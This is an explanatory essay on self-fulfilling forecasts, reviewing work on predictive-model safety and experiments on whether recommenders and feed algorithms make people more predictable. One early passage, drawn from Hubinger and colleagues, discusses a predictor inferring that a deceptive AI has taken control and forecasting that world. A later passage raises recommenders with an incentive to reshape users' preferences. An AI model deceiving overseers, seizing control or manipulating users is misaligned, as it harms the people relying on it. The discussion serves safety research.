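In a feedback loop, hiding one forecast leaves the influence of earlier ones in place. Students who have read the college's dropout forecasts for years may expect many others to leave even in a term when the college announces nothing. The cases where the forecast is hidden would then measure what students do without the current forecast, after earlier forecasts have changed their habits. To measure what students would do without any forecasts, the college would need students who had never seen one.

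### Forecasts about worlds that the predictor can't change

A predictor can't influence events that have already happened, so Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about the past. The developer could limit questions to the period between the end of the training data and the building of the model, but this rules out most useful questions. The developer could also include newer data and ask how the past would have gone if some observation had been different, but the model might then stick too closely to what it knows happened.

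Both versions require the model to represent that it isn't in the past itself. The model also has one piece of information about how the future turned out, because somebody built it. It might therefore give more weight to histories that lead to its own existence, and so predict the system that the developer wanted to leave out. Forecasting people has a simpler limitation, since a forecast of how customers behaved last year doesn't show how they'll respond to a product launching next month.

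Another option is to ask the model to predict a world in which nobody sees its forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so this condition is surprising. The model might infer that something has gone badly wrong, such as a deceptive AI taking control, and predict what would happen in that world. People could make the condition less surprising by publicly committing to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The model could still infer that somebody had tampered with the generator.

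A model's output can also affect the outcome through other predictors. Suppose company B's model forecasts the output of company A's model, and people act on B's forecast. A's output then affects the outcome even if nobody reads it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, to avoid this, the model would have to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. They are somewhat more hopeful about this than about having the model predict a world where people ignore its output, but the forecast still answers a different question from the original one. If students already consult chatbots before choosing courses, a forecast for a world without chatbots leaves out that influence on their choices.

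Ideally, a model would never take the effects of its own forecasts into account, a property Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They find it hard to define because a forecast can affect its own outcome through the people who read it and through other AI systems that anticipate it. It can also affect other forecasts by changing which questions people ask next. They don't know whether ordinary training would produce this property or how developers could make it more likely.

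## Do predictions make people more predictable? The evidence

A developer's own accuracy figures can't show whether predictors have made people more predictable, because accuracy also rises when the model improves, when the developer collects more information, or when hard-to-predict users leave. Self-fulfilling forecasts are even harder to detect, because the outcome matches the forecast.

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe "errors without error signals". They imagine police software that forecasts which areas will have high crime, and a bug that makes the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the listed areas, where they record more crime. Another uses the list only to rotate officers through the harder patrols, and keeps the number of officers in each area the same. Suppose that on a given night officers record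 a crime in 30% of areas with normal patrols and 50% of areas with extra patrols. The first captain sees the higher rate in the listed areas and concludes that the software works. The second sees 30% in both the listed and unlisted areas and looks for the fault.

The residents may have behaved identically in both precincts. King and Mertens therefore distinguish forecasts that change behaviour from forecasts that change only how someone records it. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, so the pupil learns more, or may mark the pupil's work more generously. Either way, the higher marks enter the next data set, and a model trained on them will seem to have found a pattern in people's behaviour.

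### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors sometimes use a model's forecast to decide whom to treat, and the forecast can then stay accurate because the treatment decision was bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

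They judge the model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of tumour, the result is:

| Policy | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% survive | 50% survive | 60% survive | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% survive | 30% survive | 50% survive | 0.70 |

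The patients have become easier to predict, since the uncertainty that remains after learning the tumour type has fallen from 0.94 to 0.88 bits. A hospital that monitored only AUC would see an improvement.

AUC can rise whether patients do better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through eight cases, which differ in whether doctors treat the patients with the best or the worst outlook, whether they previously treated everyone or no one, and whether AUC rose or fell. In the four cases where AUC rose, patients did worse in two and better in two. Checking calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, does reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model still forecasts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. But a model that saved lives would also fail this check. They prove that a model that stays well calibrated after release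 has changed no outcomes, and so was of no use for the decision.

These results come from proofs and simulations with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment, not from hospital records. They show that a model's accuracy after release can't establish whether it helped or harmed, but not how often hospitals mistakenly judge models that way.

### What a good test would compare

As a remedy, King and Mertens suggest a control group in which nobody uses the predictions, although they accept that urgent decisions often leave no time for one. A related design hands out random forecasts. In a school experiment that King and Mertens describe, published by Rosenthal and Jacobson in 1968, researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than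 the others. Because the children were picked at random, any accuracy the predictions later had came from their use.

Researchers testing whether people have become more predictable also need to fit a new model to each group. A model that gives an undecided viewer a 50% chance of choosing sport has a loss of 1 bit whatever the viewer picks, so its loss would stay the same if the viewer started choosing sport 95% of the time. A model refitted to the viewer's new habits would have an average loss of 0.286 bits. Researchers would also have to offer both groups the same options during the measurement, because otherwise a difference in loss could come from the options rather than the people.

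Researchers can also estimate the entropy of people's records directly and convert it into an upper limit on accuracy. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews this method, which relies on Fano's inequality. For a choice between two options, an entropy of 1 bit limits any predictor to 50% accuracy, and 0.286 bits limits it to 95%. The limit is harder to estimate for recommenders, which may choose among hundreds of millions of items, and the traditional version of the method consistently overestimates it. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found that researchers had done "only a tiny amount of work" on the predictability of recommender systems.

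Most studies measure something other than predictability, usually attitudes or the variety of what people choose. These can change without people becoming easier to predict. For example, when an opinion spreads from 20% of users to 40%, a random user's view becomes harder to guess. Uniformity can also mean either that each person's choices become narrower or that different people's choices become more alike. Someone who watches only videos about canal locks, for example, is very predictable even though hardly anyone else makes similar choices.

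### Playing against a supposed predictor

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people choose differently merely because they think an AI has predicted their choice. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

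Taking only Box B can still make sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they think the AI is right with probability *p*, they expect

Box B alone: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p)

and the first amount is larger when *p* is above two thirds.

No AI predicted anything in these studies. In the control conditions of the first two, participants learned that a random device had filled Box B. The third used hypothetical choices, such as whether to decline a job interview when another employer makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere.

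| Study | Participants | Condition | Took only Box B, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| | | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 | 601 | Random generator, with or without trying it first | 15.3% |
| | | AI | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a short chat with it | 42.0% |
| 3 | 303 | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that belief in a predictor changes what people choose. A human expert had a somewhat larger effect, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

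The reasons are less clear. In Study 2, participants with no information about the AI's record guessed on average that it would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100, just short of the two thirds that would justify taking only Box B. Those who took only Box B were no more confident in the AI than those who took both boxes. Naito and Shirado conclude that the supposed prediction narrows the futures people consider, but this is an interpretation of participants' choices and explanations. Some participants said they took only Box B to do the opposite of what the AI expected.

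The AI label also made the group harder to predict. Always guessing "both boxes" would have been right 84.7% of the time with a random generator, while the best single guess with the AI would have been right 55% to 58% of the time. The entropy of the choice was 0.62 bits with the generator and 0.98 to 0.99 bits with the AI.

Repetition had a different effect in Study 4, where 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI always predicted that about half of them would take only Box B and that the rest would take both boxes, which left Box B empty for the second group in every round. In that group, the share who took only Box B fell from roughly half to 30.6% in the last round. Naito and Shirado stress that this is still double the 15.3% in the random condition of Study 2, and they describe the behavior as surviving five failed predictions in a row. That overstates the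 result, because participants had seen only four results when they made their last choice, and the prediction had failed only in rounds where they took Box B alone. Study 4 also had no random condition, so the comparison is with people who had played once.

Over the five rounds, the accuracy of the supposed forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the rule behind them never changed. A prediction did make people easier to predict here. But the gain came from the group that kept finding Box B empty, who had good reason to start taking the certain dollar whatever they thought of the AI. Across both groups, participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, rising in this group and falling in the other.

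A lender or employer who acts on forecasts can create rewards of this kind. A few choices in one small game can't show whether people who live with predictors for years become more regular in general. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found a related response to recommenders. Participants chose differently depending on how they believed the algorithm learned and whether they thought their choices would affect later recommendations. Someone who does this might choose more consistently, to give the system a clear signal of their taste, or less consistently, to keep its suggestions varied.

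### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Evidence from a real recommender has to separate what the system offers from what people would have chosen anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) did this with automated accounts (bots) that copied real people. The researchers took 120-video histories from 125 users, 93 of them from a small group who watched mostly far-right political content. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the rest of the history. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random sidebar recommendation, and one a random homepage recommendation.

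The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The bots' videos did not become more extreme over time. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos, while homepage recommendations took longer.

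This counts against the idea that YouTube was steering people towards extremes because extreme viewers are easier to predict. A system that benefited from keeping someone on the far right would be unlikely to stop recommending far-right videos so quickly. But the histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and earlier versions may have behaved differently.

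Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study measured which videos the bots watched, and bots have no attitudes or habits to change. It also treated the difference between a person's real viewing and the recommended path as the person's own preference, even if years of recommendations had helped to form that preference.

### Experiments on people's feeds

Real users can change their minds, and several recent experiments have altered what they see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people in the United States to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

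People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative positions on policy and current events. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also became more likely to follow conservative accounts. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

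The algorithm changed users' attitudes and one kind of behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether users became more alike or easier to predict. On the Trump question, the algorithm moved opinion closer to an even split, so a forecaster who knew only which feed someone used would have found their answer harder to guess. X has far more information about each user, and its forecasts might have improved or got worse.

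*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five ranking rules favoured material such as posts that both parties would value, or news from varied sources. Together they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. Active use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

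The extension had only a small effect on attitudes and time spent, but it didn't work on people's phones. Earlier experiments with Meta, which Stray and colleagues review, found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds or from showing fewer like-minded sources.

In an experiment reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers gave young American adults incentives to follow selected political video creators during the 2024 campaign. Following progressive-minded creators moved participants' policy attitudes to the left, but didn't significantly change the political make-up of the other content they consumed on social media. Because the researchers chose the creators, this is evidence about persuasion, not about a platform's algorithm.

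### Narrower choices

Studies of entertainment and shopping measure variety, which is closer to predictability. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field experiment in which personalised podcast recommendations led people to listen more but made each person's listening less diverse. Results differ between systems. At a large North American retailer, recommendations based on recently viewed films made sales less diverse overall but did not affect the diversity of individual customers' purchases. In a book app, nudges towards unfamiliar genres widened people's selections, though people spent less time in the app.

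Better prediction can also make a population less uniform. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, explains how. A recommender that has little information about its users recommends popular titles. As its estimates improve, it can find the people who would prefer something less popular and show them that instead. Even if nobody's taste changes, viewers as a group then see a wider range of titles, and the system's predictions about each viewer are right more often.

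*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 recent subscribers to a news service and used entropy to measure how widely their reading was spread over groups of related articles. The average entropy fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July. The paper suggests that recommendation rankings contributed, but the study had no control group. New readers may settle into favourite subjects on any news site, and the number of articles in the groups fell over the period.

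| Study | Attitudes | Variety of behaviour | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Not measured | Recommended videos were less partisan; variety not measured | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Moved on policy, not on party | Accounts followed changed; variety not measured | Not measured |
| Stray and colleagues | Hostility between parties fell slightly | Time spent changed; variety not measured | Not measured |
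| *How social media creators shape mass politics* | Moved left | No significant change in political mix | Not measured |
| Podcast experiment | Not measured | Each person's listening narrowed | Not measured |
| *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* | Not measured | Reading narrowed, with no control group | Suggested by lower entropy |

### Have deployed systems already done it?

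The randomised podcast experiment supports the claim because personalisation narrowed individual choices, and narrower choices are usually easier to predict. People have also used recommenders for much longer than any experiment lasts. About three quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the algorithmic feed at the start, and switching it off for some of them had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Experiments that only remove an algorithm could therefore miss changes it made years ago. The biased writing assistants changed attitudes within a single session, so longer exposure might do more, and even a small yearly change would matter across billions of users.

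Nobody has shown that predictions make people themselves more predictable. People may listen more narrowly because they are offered a narrower selection, and they might choose as widely as before if the selection changed. The political evidence also doesn't fit Russell's account well, since YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than what its most partisan users watched, and X's algorithm changed people's opinions without making them more partisan.

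In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could do what Russell describes. He doubts that present systems do, because changing people is hard and systems gain more by matching people's existing tastes. He also distinguishes preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may predictably watch its next few videos without any change in what they want. In the discussion that followed, a commenter noted that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. This suggests that some systems may have had an incentive to change users, but not that they did so.

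The case against Russell's full claim, about changed preferences and political extremes, is stronger than the case against the modest claim that some services narrow what people choose while they use them. Neither claim has been properly tested, though some of the data exist. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions by people they had randomly assigned to different rankings. Researchers could fit the same kind of predictor separately to each group to see whether any ranking made its users' actions easier to predict. Because the groups saw different posts, researchers would have to give every group the same feed afterwards and measure again to find out whether the people themselves had changed.
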